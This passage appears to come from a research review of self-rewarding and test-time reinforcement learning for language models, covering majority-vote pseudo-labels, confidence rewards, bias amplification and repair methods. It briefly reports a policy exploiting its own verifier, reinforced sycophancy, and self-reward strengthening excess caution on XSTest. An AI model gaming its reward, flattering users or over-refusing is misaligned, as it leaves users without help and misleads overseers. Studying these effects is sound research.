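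Of these results, the DPO experiment is the best evidence about self-reward. It always prefers the newest output, regardless of quality, and this favours the model's current habits, as a vote or a confidence score often does. Test-time reinforcement learning also normally continues from the latest parameters. The imitation results mainly show that training on self-written text is not enough to strengthen a trait reliably, but they don't show that a trait will stay level once the text is scored. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, which compares self-improving models to the evolution of human culture, supports the same distinction. According to Roe and colleagues, it proves that a model's prior biases grow under its theory of repeated learning, and its experiment used DPO on the model's own outputs to study a bias in response length.

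### Which traits does a score favour?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a condition under which a learned reward strengthens a trait. Under weak optimisation, a model becomes more likely to agree with the user if agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than other responses. Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. The paper studies rewards based on human preferences, but the same reasoning applies when the model scores its own responses.

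For example, suppose half of the agreeing responses score 1 and half score 0, while every other response scores 0.7. Agreeing responses have the lower average, and a full update with β = 1 reduces their odds by about 8%. With β = 0.1, the same update multiplies their odds by ten, because it strongly favours the responses that score 1. A self-judge that gives flattery lower scores on average could therefore still strengthen it, if the most skilful flattery scores very high.

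### Political leaning over repeated training

In an earlier experiment on repeated imitation, a political leaning did grow. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-2, a small model released in 2019. The researchers trained it on 1,518 US news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centre and right-leaning outlets, and had it write continuations of them. They then trained a new version on those continuations, and repeated the process for ten generations. A classifier trained on other articles labelled each output as left, centre or right.

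Before any of this training, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles leaned right and 47.9% were in the centre. The share that leaned right rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced real articles, peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation and then levelled off. The text also deteriorated until it was largely incoherent by the tenth generation, and a classifier trained on real journalism may not label such text reliably.

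The contrast with the findings of Roe and colleagues may arise because GPT-2 wrote the articles using greedy decoding, which is already a form of sharpening. If a model would continue a passage with right-leaning wording 55% of the time, greedy decoding can produce that wording every time, so the next generation learns from a one-sided sample. Selecting probable text in this way resembles a confidence reward, although no explicit score was involved. The 2025 version of *Bias Amplification* also reports statistical simulations in which bias grows without any sampling error.

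Keeping 10% of the real articles in each training set reduced the right-leaning share in the tenth generation to 41.9%. The same method failed in a second experiment, where GPT-2 first trained only on centre articles. The centre share still rose from 72.9% to 88.2%, which is unsurprising because the real articles added each time were also centre articles.

The researchers argue that growing bias and declining quality have different causes, because they were associated with changes in mostly different neurons. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 were associated with bias and 1,033 with quality, including 389 with both. But two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 364 neurons on average, so the overlap is no smaller than expected by chance. The centre-only experiment is better evidence that a leaning can grow without visible damage, because the leaning increased while text quality held up.

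### Agents that train on failed actions

An agent that takes many steps on one task can train on a record of its own actions. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) updated agents every five steps during simulated household tasks or software bug fixing. Each update used ordinary next-token prediction on recent text from the task, without a reward. In one version, this text was the agent's latest reasoning and action.

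Training can reinforce failed actions because it makes an action more likely whether or not it worked. When an agent got stuck and repeated a failed action, it kept being trained on that action. On the household tasks, the text in failed attempts became repetitive early and stayed that way, while successful attempts kept producing new text. In later updates during failed attempts, the KL divergence from the original model rose above 2.0.

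The researchers then reduced the training weight of phrases that had appeared in earlier updates. A phrase seen three times before, for example, counted a quarter as much as a new one. This kept the divergence below 0.5. Qwen3.5-9B completed 50.7% of the household tasks without training, 53.1% with unfiltered training on its own text and 55.7% with the reduced weights. Gemma-3-12B completed 22.4%, 22.1% and 24.3%, respectively.

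Unfiltered training therefore did little harm on average, even though it could reinforce a failing agent's behaviour. The researchers treat repetition as a warning sign and don't claim that it causes failure by itself. They discarded the updates after each task, so a bad habit couldn't carry over to the next one. An accurate reward could have penalised the failed actions, but a majority vote might not have, since a stuck agent is likely to propose the same action in most of its rollouts.

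### Caution and social bias under self-reward

van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, checked for side effects of a confidence reward. Their models, which had at most 7 billion parameters, wrote ten responses to each question. A program ranked these by the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, averaged over the final answer. If the top two tokens had probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, for example, the gap was 0.85. Training then favoured the responses with larger gaps.

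To check for bias, the researchers had GPT-4o compare the trained and original models' responses to XSTest, a set of prompts that tests for excessive caution, such as refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's responses 50.7% of the time after training on maths, 51.8% after training on commonsense questions, and 63.2% after training on the XSTest prompts themselves. The researchers took the first two results to mean that training had not amplified bias, and the third to mean that it had reinforced the model's existing caution.

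This is consistent with the refusal experiments, where maths alone changed little and safety-related prompts changed a lot. But a preference near 50% doesn't prove that behaviour stayed the same, because improvements on some prompts could offset losses on others. It is also unclear whether GPT-4o's 63% preference was for the extra caution or for something else about the responses. van Niekerk and colleagues also warn that repeated rounds of unconstrained self-reward could fit a model to its own biases and make it more sycophantic.

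XSTest doesn't measure stereotypes or political leanings. No published experiment appears to have measured a model's social bias before and after training it on its own judgements of its outputs against a stated criterion. The closest evidence comes from models trained on rewards they didn't supply themselves.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) used rewards based on human judgements. It measured bias on a scale from −1, where the model always contradicts the stereotype, to 1, where the model always follows it. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10 on Winogender, a test of gender stereotypes about occupations. On BBQ, a broader test, scores for ambiguous questions rose in 10 of 11 categories.

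The judge's biases may also differ between groups. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading reward models, which score responses for training, favour stereotypes about gender and profession but disfavour those about race and religion. These opposite biases can cancel out, making the overall bias look close to zero. Training on such scores could strengthen some stereotypes and weaken others without changing the average.

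Training on majority votes could turn a slight tendency to stereotype into a constant one. Suppose a model follows a stereotype 55% of the time on each of 100 questions and contradicts it 45% of the time, for a bias score of 0.10. If training makes the model always give its majority answer to each question, the score rises to 1. A second model, which always follows the stereotype on 55 questions and always contradicts it on the other 45, also starts at 0.10, but the same training leaves its score unchanged, so the starting score alone isn't enough to predict the result.

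The questions users ask matter too, because they are the training set. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* that a model that keeps serving one group badly will receive fewer queries from that group. A model that trains on its users' questions would then learn less from the people it already serves worst.

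A stated criterion could counter a stereotype when a question has a defensible answer. For example, ambiguous BBQ questions describe two people without enough information to say which one did something, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A judge that scores answers by whether the text supports them should reject a guess based on a stereotype, even if most rollouts make that guess. But if the model, acting as judge, rates its own stereotyped guess as plausible, training will strengthen the stereotype.

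## What can be repaired using only the model's own signals?

Repairs that need no answer key work in one of two ways. Some handle the model's votes more carefully, so that a weak or unlucky vote does less harm. Others give the model a second task, such as rephrasing the question, to gather evidence the vote leaves out.

### Three measures of a misleading reward

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, use three measures to describe how a self-reward can mislead training. For a group of G rollouts, let r_i be the reward used in training, r_i* the reward that the true answer would give, and r̃_i the reward that the model's own rollouts would give by themselves. Then

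noise = (1/G) Σ_i |r_i − r_i*|

coupling = 1 − (1/G) Σ_i |r_i − r̃_i|

skew = U/O − p/(1 − p)

U is the average under-reward (how far rewards fall below r_i*), O is the average over-reward (how far they exceed it), and p is the share of rollouts that are correct. If reward errors were equally likely on correct and wrong rollouts, the skew would be zero. A negative skew means over-reward dominates.

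Suppose a model writes ten rollouts for each of two questions. On the first question, eight are correct and the vote makes no errors. On the second, six share a wrong answer, two are correct and two give other wrong answers. The vote wrongly gives the six a reward of 1 and the two correct ones a reward of 0. Over all 20 rollouts, the noise is 0.4 and the skew is 2/6 − 10/10, or −0.67. The coupling is 1, as always when one model supplies the whole vote. On the second question alone, the skew would be slightly positive, so it reveals a vote's tendency to over-reward only when computed across questions.

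Tan and colleagues compared the damage from each fault by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 375,000 generated arithmetic problems and corrupting the true rewards. More noise lowered final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. At the same level of noise, over-reward did more harm than under-reward. Stronger coupling amplified the updates, whether the majority was right or wrong.

They also trained the model on majority votes while using the answer key to correct some of the reward errors. Accuracy was 57.6% with no corrections, 66.6% with a tenth of the over-rewards corrected, 83.1% with half corrected, and 96.0% with all corrected. Correcting all the under-rewards instead gave 74.8%.

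The model reached 96.0% by learning only from questions where its majority answer was right. When a wrong answer wins the vote and the answer key removes its rewards, every rollout on that question has a reward of 0, so GRPO skips the question. Training with true answers on every question gave a similar result (93.2%). On this task, a model that could recognise its wrong majorities would lose almost nothing by skipping those questions.

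### Two copies of one model

RLER, the remedy that Tan and colleagues propose, takes rewards from an ensemble, by default two copies of the same model. Each copy writes eight rollouts per question, and all 16 together determine the reward. The copies train on different halves of the questions, and their answers diverge mostly within the first fifth of training. At the end, RLER merges their parameters into a single model.

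Pooling votes across copies can overrule one copy's mistake. Suppose five of the first copy's rollouts answer 12 and three answer 15, so its own vote would reward 12. If two of the second copy's rollouts answer 12 and six answer 15, the pooled vote rewards 15 instead, by nine votes to seven.

RLER also softens close votes. If s_i is the share of the pool that gave the same answer as rollout i, a_i is that answer and y* is the winning answer, the reward is

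r_i = (1 − α) · s_i + α · 1[a_i = y*]

where α is the winner's share, adjusted for the model's token probabilities. With α = 0.5, a winner with half the pool earns 0.75 and a runner-up with 30% earns 0.15, where a plain vote would give 1 and 0. The winner still earns the most, so this doesn't reverse a wrong vote. When support is weak, RLER also trains on fewer of the winner's rollouts.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO and tested the method on six sets of competition maths problems. They also tested it on the arithmetic problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is the share of arithmetic problems on which at least one of 16 attempts was correct.

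| Reward | Competition maths | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7 | 41.5 | 89.2 |
| Model as judge | 13.4 | 48.3 | 70.6 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 57.4 | 60.2 |
| Self-certainty | 33.7 | 60.4 | 61.5 |
| RLER, two copies | 37.5 | 69.2 | 72.2 |
| True answers | 38.9 | 93.2 | 95.5 |

On competition maths, RLER reached about 96% of the accuracy of training on true answers, but the model already had much of that accuracy before training. RLER achieved 89% of the improvement that true answers produced, compared with 55% for the vote. On arithmetic, the figures were only 54% and 31%.

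The arithmetic problems are the better test of the reward. In earlier experiments, Qwen models improved on maths benchmarks even with random rewards, but Tan and colleagues found no such gain on arithmetic. The last column also shows that on at least 17% of the problems, the model sometimes found the right answer before RLER training but did not find it in 16 attempts afterwards. When the model was trained with true answers instead, the share of problems it could solve in 16 attempts went up.

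Most of RLER's advantage comes from pooling the votes of several copies of the model. With four copies on arithmetic, pooling alone raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.6%, and the other components raised it to 71.5%. But the copies add little independent information. During the DAPO training, the pooled vote was more accurate than the average copy by 0.5 points at the start, 4.9 points two-fifths of the way through and 2.1 points at the end. The copies can catch mistakes that one of them picks up during training, but they share the original model's errors on questions where its most common answer is wrong.

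### Why a weak vote can get a strong push

Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the damage from noisy votes to GRPO itself. If a share p of the rollouts match the pseudo-label, dividing by the standard deviation gives each of them an advantage of

√((1 − p) / p)

Each matching rollout gets +1 when 16 of 32 match, but +2.65 when only four do. This makes sense with an answer key, because four correct solutions are rare and valuable. With a vote, four matches mean the rollouts barely agreed, so the label is probably unreliable.

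The effect on a whole question is smaller, because fewer rollouts receive the larger advantage. In a table of answer probabilities, the average push towards the winner is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) with GRPO's normalisation and to p(1 − p) with fixed advantages. A question with four matches therefore gets 66% of the push of an evenly split question with GRPO's normalisation, and 44% with fixed advantages.

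When Yu and colleagues gave every match +1 and every other rollout −1, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 20.6% on AIME 2024 and 75.0% on MATH-500. With ordinary GRPO, it reached 15.8% and 73.0%.

Their full method, DDRL, also chooses which rollouts to train on. When they sampled 64 responses to each of 933 past AIME problems, answers that appeared at most five times were usually wrong, and answers that appeared at least 45 times were usually right. Answers in between were hard to classify. DDRL therefore takes at most half of its training rollouts from the most common answer and fills the rest with the rarest answers. Suppose 30 of 64 rollouts give one answer, 20 give another and 14 are scattered. DDRL trains on 16 of the 30, all 14 scattered ones and only two of the 20. If the second answer is correct, few of its rollouts are penalized.

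After this training, DDRL samples 128 new responses to each question, keeps some that match the majority answer and trains the model to imitate them. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500 as Yu and colleagues added these parts.

| Model | Majority vote | With selection and fixed advantages | With final imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.9 | 47.0 | 52.9 |
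| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 41.5 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.3 | 39.7 | 39.8 |

On Llama, almost all of the gain came from reducing noise. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had the largest gain, 5.9 of the 7 points came from the imitation stage, which makes the model more likely to give its majority answers. That stage took three to five minutes, while up to 72 minutes of extra reinforcement learning made little difference. On the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DDRL beat voting by only 1.4 points.

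### Giving less weight to uncertain votes

Wang and colleagues, whose formula separates wrong population majorities from unlucky samples, designed a training objective to limit the harm from unlucky samples. Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, trains on pairs of responses, one with the winning answer and one without. Let κ be the share of rollouts that gave the winning answer. Let ν_i, between 0 and 1, measure how strongly the current model prefers the winning response in pair i, relative to the model at the start of the round. For N pairs on one question, the loss is

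−β_x · log[ (1/N) Σ_i ν_i^(1/β_x) ], with β_x = 2κ

Each pair then contributes to the update in proportion to w_i · (1 − ν_i), where the weight w_i is proportional to ν_i^(1/β_x). When κ is small, most of the weight goes to pairs that the model already ranks in the order the label gives. For these pairs 1 − ν_i is small, so the update is smaller. For two pairs with ν = 0.8 and ν = 0.4, the contributions sum to 0.35 if the winner had three-quarters of the votes and 0.28 if it had a quarter.

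In practice, the effect may be much weaker. Every pair starts a round at ν = 0.5, so all pairs initially get equal weight whatever κ is. With Wang and colleagues' settings, a sevenfold change in the odds between two responses moves ν only from 0.50 to 0.55. For pairs at those two values, lowering κ from 0.75 to 0.25 reduces the push by less than 1%.

With β_x fixed at 2, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500. The AMC drop is about three of 83 problems, so chance may explain some of it.

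PC-Dr.DPO has two other components. One chooses the winning answer by adding up how much the previous update raised the log-probability of the responses behind each answer. This can select a less common answer, but only one that training was already promoting. The other stores a question's rollouts when they all agree, and trains the model on them if a later vote picks a different answer. This raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 from 56.3% to 58.4%, but it preserves unanimous answers whether they are right or wrong.

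Wang and colleagues compared PC-Dr.DPO with majority voting, an entropy reward and Co-Reward, using five small models and six benchmarks. PC-Dr.DPO beat the strongest rival in 18 of the 30 settings and tied with it in six, though in two of those ties every method collapsed. Its clearest advantage was on the MMLU-Pro maths questions, where it raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score from 53.6% to 64.7%, whereas majority voting lowered it.

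The weighting can't protect against a wrong answer that nearly all the rollouts share, because κ is then close to 1 and the question gets a full-strength update. On AIME 2025, where almost all of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's labels were wrong, PC-Dr.DPO collapsed along with the others.

### Rewarding rare answers that the model is sure of

Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, observed that many correct minority answers come from rollouts with low token entropy, meaning that the model was fairly certain of each step. Their method, DARE, uses this to reward answers outside the majority. If n of M rollouts give answer a and their average entropy is u, the reward is

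r(a) = p̂(a) + α · (1 − n/M) · (1 − u)

The first term, p̂(a), is proportional to n/u, so it favours common and confident answers. The second term is a bonus for rare and confident answers, with α between 0 and 1. DARE also drops answers whose p̂ falls below a threshold.

DARE can give the highest reward to an answer other than the majority answer. Suppose 60% of the rollouts give one answer with entropy 0.5, 20% give a second with entropy 0.2, and 20% give a third with entropy 0.5. With α = 0.5, their rewards are 0.56, 0.70 and 0.35, so the second answer gets the highest reward even though it has a third as many rollouts as the first.

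Du and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scores 19.8% on AIME 2024 with DARE, against 15.8% with majority voting. They describe this as a 25.3% relative improvement, but it amounts to about one more problem solved out of 30. The average gain over five benchmarks was 2.6 points for this model and 2.0 for Qwen3-1.7B. DARE uses the model's certainty, which the vote ignores, but it fails when the model is more certain of its mistakes than of its correct solutions.

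### Asking the same question in other words

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Harmony*, give the model the additional role of rephrasing the question. Their assumption is that a correct answer depends on the question's meaning, so its probability should be about the same for both wordings, while the probabilities of wrong answers should vary. If p₀ and p₁ are an answer's shares of the rollouts under the original and the new wording, the pseudo-label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean:

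2 · p₀ · p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

The harmonic mean is low if either share is low. In the example below, a different wrong answer is popular under each wording.

| Answer | Original wording | New wording | Sum | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Wrong answer 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Wrong answer 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.09 |

Counting all the votes together would pick the first wrong answer, while the harmonic mean picks the correct one. But if the first wrong answer kept its 60% under the new wording, it would win under either rule.

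The researchers derive the harmonic mean as an approximation to a measure that rewards informative answers and penalises dependence on the wording. The proof requires p₀ + p₁ to be below 1 for every answer. They say a majority vote can solve the cases this excludes, but those include every case where the majority is confidently wrong, with a wrong answer averaging half the votes or more.

The second wording gives independent information to the extent that the model's errors depend on phrasing. Paraphrasing might remove a misleading phrase, but it would not fill a gap in the model's knowledge of geometry. The model also writes the paraphrase itself, so it can carry over a misreading of the original question. In the implementation, the model rephrases the question and solves the new version in a single response, and earns a reward only if the final answer matches the pseudo-label.

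*Self-Harmony* reports that its method, using 16 rollouts for each wording, came first in 28 of 30 settings and had no training failures. The models had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 60.5% to 91.6% on GSM8K, and Qwen3-4B rose from 60.2% to 78.5% on MATH-500.

Paraphrasing isn't enough by itself. Co-Reward also uses a second wording of each question, but in the PC-Dr.DPO experiments it beat plain voting in only two of 30 settings. Tan and colleagues, however, found that a version of Co-Reward scored 35.3%, against 33.0% for voting. The benefit may therefore depend on how a method combines the two sets of answers and on the training set-up.

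### Comparing one solution per answer

*Beyond Majority Voting: Self-Reflective Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SR-TTRL, which chooses a pseudo-label without regard to how often each answer appeared. A program groups the rollouts by answer and takes one from each group. The model then summarises these solutions, compares them and selects the most plausible.

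The new information comes from the reasoning in each solution. Comparing two conflicting solutions may reveal the step where one goes wrong, which a count of final answers can't do. But the same model makes the comparison, and unlike a judge that answers the question first, it sees the candidate solutions before deciding, so a polished wrong one can sway it. Ignoring the counts also discards useful evidence on questions where the majority is usually right.

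Wu, Tan and colleagues report that SR-TTRL raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.1% to 55.8%, which is 9.1 points more than majority-vote training achieved. They also found that SR-TTRL's pseudo-labels were substantially more accurate. This suggests that, at least on these problems, comparing solutions identified correct answers more reliably than counting them did.

### Practising on invented problems

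*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-8B for a single programming problem by having it practise on related problems it writes itself, without scoring its answers to the target problem. One small set of added parameters turns the model into a proposer, which writes the practice problems, and another turns it into a solver.

The proposer first writes a Python program, then a problem statement and test inputs to match it. A Python interpreter runs the program on these inputs to produce the expected outputs. The solver earns a reward of 1 if its own program passes every test. If the solver succeeds on a share q of its attempts, the proposer earns

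1 − 2 · |q − ½|

This is 1 for a problem the solver gets right half the time, 0.2 for one it gets right 90% of the time, and 0 for one it always or never solves.

One target problem was to find the largest common divisor obtainable by choosing K numbers from a list, with one number fixed in advance. The proposer wrote an easier problem about finding the largest number that divides at least K entries, another about counting how many entries each divisor divides, and a third that combined the two ideas for each entry in the list.

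Yoshiyama and colleagues tested the method on LiveCodeBench problems that the original model solved in some attempts but fewer than 70%. The share of correct programs rose by 35 percentage points without any means of checking solutions to the target problems. They compared the method with plain sampling, prompts that the model revised using feedback, and a vote that grouped programs by their outputs.

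The vote did slightly better than self-play when the correct behaviour was the most common one. When the correct behaviour ranked second, the vote's accuracy dropped sharply, below that of self-play. When the correct behaviour ranked third or lower, the vote failed, but self-play still solved some problems. This is direct evidence that a model can overcome a wrong majority without any information about the target answer.

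The method does use outside information of another kind, because the interpreter determines what each practice program outputs. This makes the model less likely to settle on a wrong answer to its own exercises than it would be with a vote. The advantage depends on having a tool like the interpreter, and there isn't one for checking essays or medical advice.

The cause of the gain is also uncertain, because none of the three methods compared with self-play changes the model's parameters, and most of the improvement came within ten training steps. Part of it might have come from practice on programming problems in general. Self-play brought almost no improvement when the original model solved the target in fewer than about 10% of attempts.

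### Can a model recognise its own wrong majorities?

Wang and colleagues, who developed PC-Dr.DPO, claim that a wrong population majority is in general impossible to identify without outside supervision. This is easy to prove for vote counts. Suppose a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time on two questions, and the correct answer is A on the first and B on the second. Any rule that uses only the counts must treat both questions the same way, so it fails on one of them.

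Some methods use signals other than vote counts. DARE uses the model's certainty, Self-Harmony uses its answers to a paraphrase of the question, and SR-TTRL uses its comparison of solutions. Each of these signals could differ between the two questions and so reveal which majority is wrong. If the claim is that no internal signal carries any information about wrong majorities, all three methods give reason to doubt it. They don't refute the weaker claim that no internal signal guarantees a correct verdict. *TRUER* similarly argues that the signals in Self-Harmony and SR-TTRL may not be enough to reject a wrong majority if they share the model's reasoning errors.

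Average accuracy is weak evidence of what a model can repair using only its own signals, since a method can raise it just by making votes less noisy. The self-play results are more convincing because Yoshiyama and colleagues separated the problems by how common the correct solution was. Even there, the model learnt from other problems until its answers to the target problem changed, without ever identifying its majority answer as wrong.

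*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* tracks another internal signal, how often a question's winning answer has changed over recent training steps. If the answer changes often and then suddenly stops changing, a wrong answer may be taking over. But a wrong answer that dominates from the start doesn't produce this pattern, so the signal can't distinguish it from a correct answer that also dominates from the start.

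Even an informative signal can lower label accuracy if wrong majorities are uncommon. Suppose a method replaces 40% of wrong majorities with the correct answer, but replaces 10% of correct majorities with a wrong one. Label accuracy rises from 70% to 75% if 30% of the majorities are wrong, but falls from 90% to 85% if only 10% are wrong. Deciding when to use such a method therefore requires estimating how often the model's majority is wrong, which can't be done from the model's agreement with itself.

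## How much outside information does correction need?

An external check can help correct wrong majority answers because its result doesn't change when the model's beliefs do. As He and colleagues put it, "A compiler does not become a weaker verifier as the model improves". Suppose a trainer scores a response, updates the model and scores the same response again. The majority-vote score may flip because the other rollouts have changed, and a confidence score will move with the model's probabilities, but a Python interpreter will still evaluate 7 × 3 − 2 as 19.

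To correct a model, a check must stay fixed and also add information that the model's beliefs lack. Labels taken once from the original model's votes never change, but they contain only what that model already believed. A frozen copy of the model acting as judge has the same limit. The table orders four methods by how much outside information they add.

| Method | What comes from outside | What models still supply |
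|---|---|---|
| The model applies written rules to its own answer | The rules | The verdict |
| Programs run against the model's own tests | What each program outputs | The output each test expects |
| Votes weighted by executed calculations | The results of the calculations | The choice of what to calculate |
| A critic retrained on labelled questions | True answers to other questions | The critic's scores on the test questions |

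### A model that checks its own arithmetic

He and colleagues tried the first method on Countdown number puzzles. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and validated them on 1,000 others. After each attempt, they prompted the model to check its expression without looking for a better one. The expression had to use each given number exactly once, contain only arithmetic operators and equal the target. The model then answered true or false.

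Accuracy improved steadily in both models and ended well above the level reached with a reward for average log-probability per token. The comparison didn't include majority voting, which had lasted longer than that confidence reward in the researchers' earlier tests, so the result doesn't show how much self-verification adds to a vote.

The training reward was almost certainly the model's own verdict, with a program that evaluates each expression used only to measure progress. The paper is ambiguous about this because one sentence assigns "reward score computation" to the program, which would make this ordinary training with an outside checker. However, the comparison has a separate run that trains on the program's scores, and the paper calls the self-verification reward the "proxy reward used during training". The paper also tracks how often that reward matched the true one, which would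 be 100% of the time if the program had supplied it.

He and colleagues nevertheless treat self-verification as an external reward, because checking a Countdown solution is much easier than finding one. By the definition above, only the rules are external, while the model that judges solutions keeps changing during training.

Reward accuracy, here the share of the model's verdicts that matched the program's, fell around step 200, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy trying to exploit the verifier. Accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of puzzles solved kept rising. Accuracy could have recovered without the model becoming a better judge, because a lenient judge is right more often when more of the answers are correct. For example, a judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones gives the right verdict 35% of the time if the policy solves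 20% of the puzzles, and 65% of the time if it solves 60%. The rise in solved puzzles is better evidence that the reward worked. Even a judge this lenient favours correct answers on average, though a policy could still exploit it by finding a type of wrong answer that it always accepts.

The wording of the rules also mattered. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learnt with the detailed prompt but not with a shorter checklist adapted from Simonds and colleagues. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B learnt with both, starting above 60% accuracy and finishing above 80%. A model that follows instructions poorly may not apply the rules at all, in which case they add no outside information.

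*Trust, But Verify* (2025) proposes using a rule-based checker to reward a model both for solving problems and for accurately judging its own solutions. This ties its judgments to actual correctness during training, but only on problems that a rule can check.

### Programs and tests from the same model

An interpreter shows what a program outputs on a given input, so no model has to guess. *CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this information to improve a model's programs and tests together. The model writes 16 programs for a problem and 16 tests, each with an input and an expected output. It works out each expected output four times, and the system keeps the test only if at least three of the results agree.

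The system then runs every program on every test and repeats four steps for up to five rounds:

- It replaces programs that fail every test.
- It rewrites the test that the fewest programs pass, ignoring tests that none pass.
- It takes the test with the highest pass rate below 100% and has the model repair the programs that fail it.
- It replaces tests that every program passes or every program fails.

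Finally, it picks the program that passes the most tests. If several tie, it runs them on new inputs and chooses from the largest group whose outputs agree.

Hu and colleagues measured best-of-N accuracy, the share of problems for which the chosen program is correct. Averaged over the models they tested, it rose from 37.8% with simple best-of-16 selection to 45.3%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 22.1% to 33.2%, about the same as the 32.9% reached by a version that other researchers had trained on 4,500 problems with correct tests. The share of Qwen's tests that were correct rose from 14.6% to 78.3%, but the average accuracy of its programs rose only from 19.0% to 23.3%. Using the improved tests to choose among the original model's programs gave 31.9%, so most of the gain came from better selection.

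The method also helped DeepSeek-V3.2, a 685-billion-parameter model far larger than almost any other in this literature. Its average score rose from 65.7% to 68.2%, and its score on problems from the competition site CodeForces rose from 39.3% to 50.0%.

These steps change a pool of candidates but not the model's parameters, so nothing carries over to the next problem. Niu and colleagues would class this as test-time scaling. They note that verified candidates can also supply a training signal, but Hu and colleagues didn't use them for training.

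The interpreter can't check whether a test's expected output is correct. Suppose a problem asks for the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the model overlooks the word "distinct". For the list 5, 5, 3, its program returns 5, and the expected output in its test is also 5. The incorrect program passes the test, while a correct program, which returns 3, fails it.

A short calculation shows when such agreement takes over. Let ρ be the share of tests that are correct. A correct program passes exactly those tests. Suppose a wrong program passes a share a of the correct tests and a share b of the wrong ones. The correct program then passes more tests only if

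ρ > b / (1 − a + b)

With a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, 14% of the tests need to be correct. If the wrong program shares more of the tests' mistakes and b rises to 0.6, half need to be correct. Hu and colleagues derive a similar threshold and warn that a model too weak for the problems can fall below it, and then wrong tests and wrong code dominate the selection.

Their repair step can make a common misreading worse. If most of the programs share the misreading, a test with the same mistake will have a high pass rate, so the system may use that test to "repair" the correct programs. Asking the model for the expected output four times doesn't help if it misreads the problem every time. The practice problems in *Test-Time Self-Play* avoided this because the interpreter produced the expected outputs.

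### Votes that a tool has checked

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds execution to majority-vote training, which does change the model. A second language model turns the calculations in each rollout into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the rollout's final answer, the rollout counts as ω votes instead of one:

y* = argmax_a Σ_i w_i · 1[a_i = a], where w_i = ω if rollout i passes and 1 otherwise

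Suppose 30 of 64 rollouts share a wrong answer, 10 give the correct one, and the rest are scattered. With ω = 5, each rollout that passes counts as five votes and each that fails counts as one. If two of the 30 and eight of the 10 pass, the correct answer wins by 42 votes to 38. If five of the 30 pass instead of two, the wrong answer wins by 50 to 42.

The weighted vote beat the plain vote in all 15 comparisons, which covered five models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and three maths benchmarks. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, from 15.8% to 20.8%, a difference of one and a half problems out of 30. Most of the gains on AMC and MATH-500 were smaller than the spread between runs, so the consistency of the gains is better evidence than the size of any one. With checks, 16 rollouts per question scored 20.0% on AIME and used 60% fewer tokens than 64 rollouts without checks.

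The checks were unreliable. The usual verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model, classified about 73% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's rollouts correctly, but most of the rollouts it approved were wrong. Approved rollouts were still more likely to be right than unapproved ones, which is enough to improve a vote. Giving approved rollouts extra weight worked better than ignoring all the unapproved ones. With a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier, the labels could be less stable than those from a plain vote.

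About half of the AIME gain didn't require a tool. The verifier raised accuracy from 15.8% to 18.3% without running any code, and running code raised it to 20.8%. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B verified its own rollouts with the interpreter, it reached only 16.7%. But Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B did almost as well verifying their own rollouts as they did with the separate coding model.

Since the Python program follows the rollout's reasoning, it can catch a calculation error more easily than a mistake in setting up the problem. Suppose a question asks how many two-digit numbers are divisible by 3 or 5. A rollout that adds 30 multiples of 3 to 18 multiples of 5 gets 48, and the program will return the same sum. The right answer is 42, because six numbers are multiples of both.

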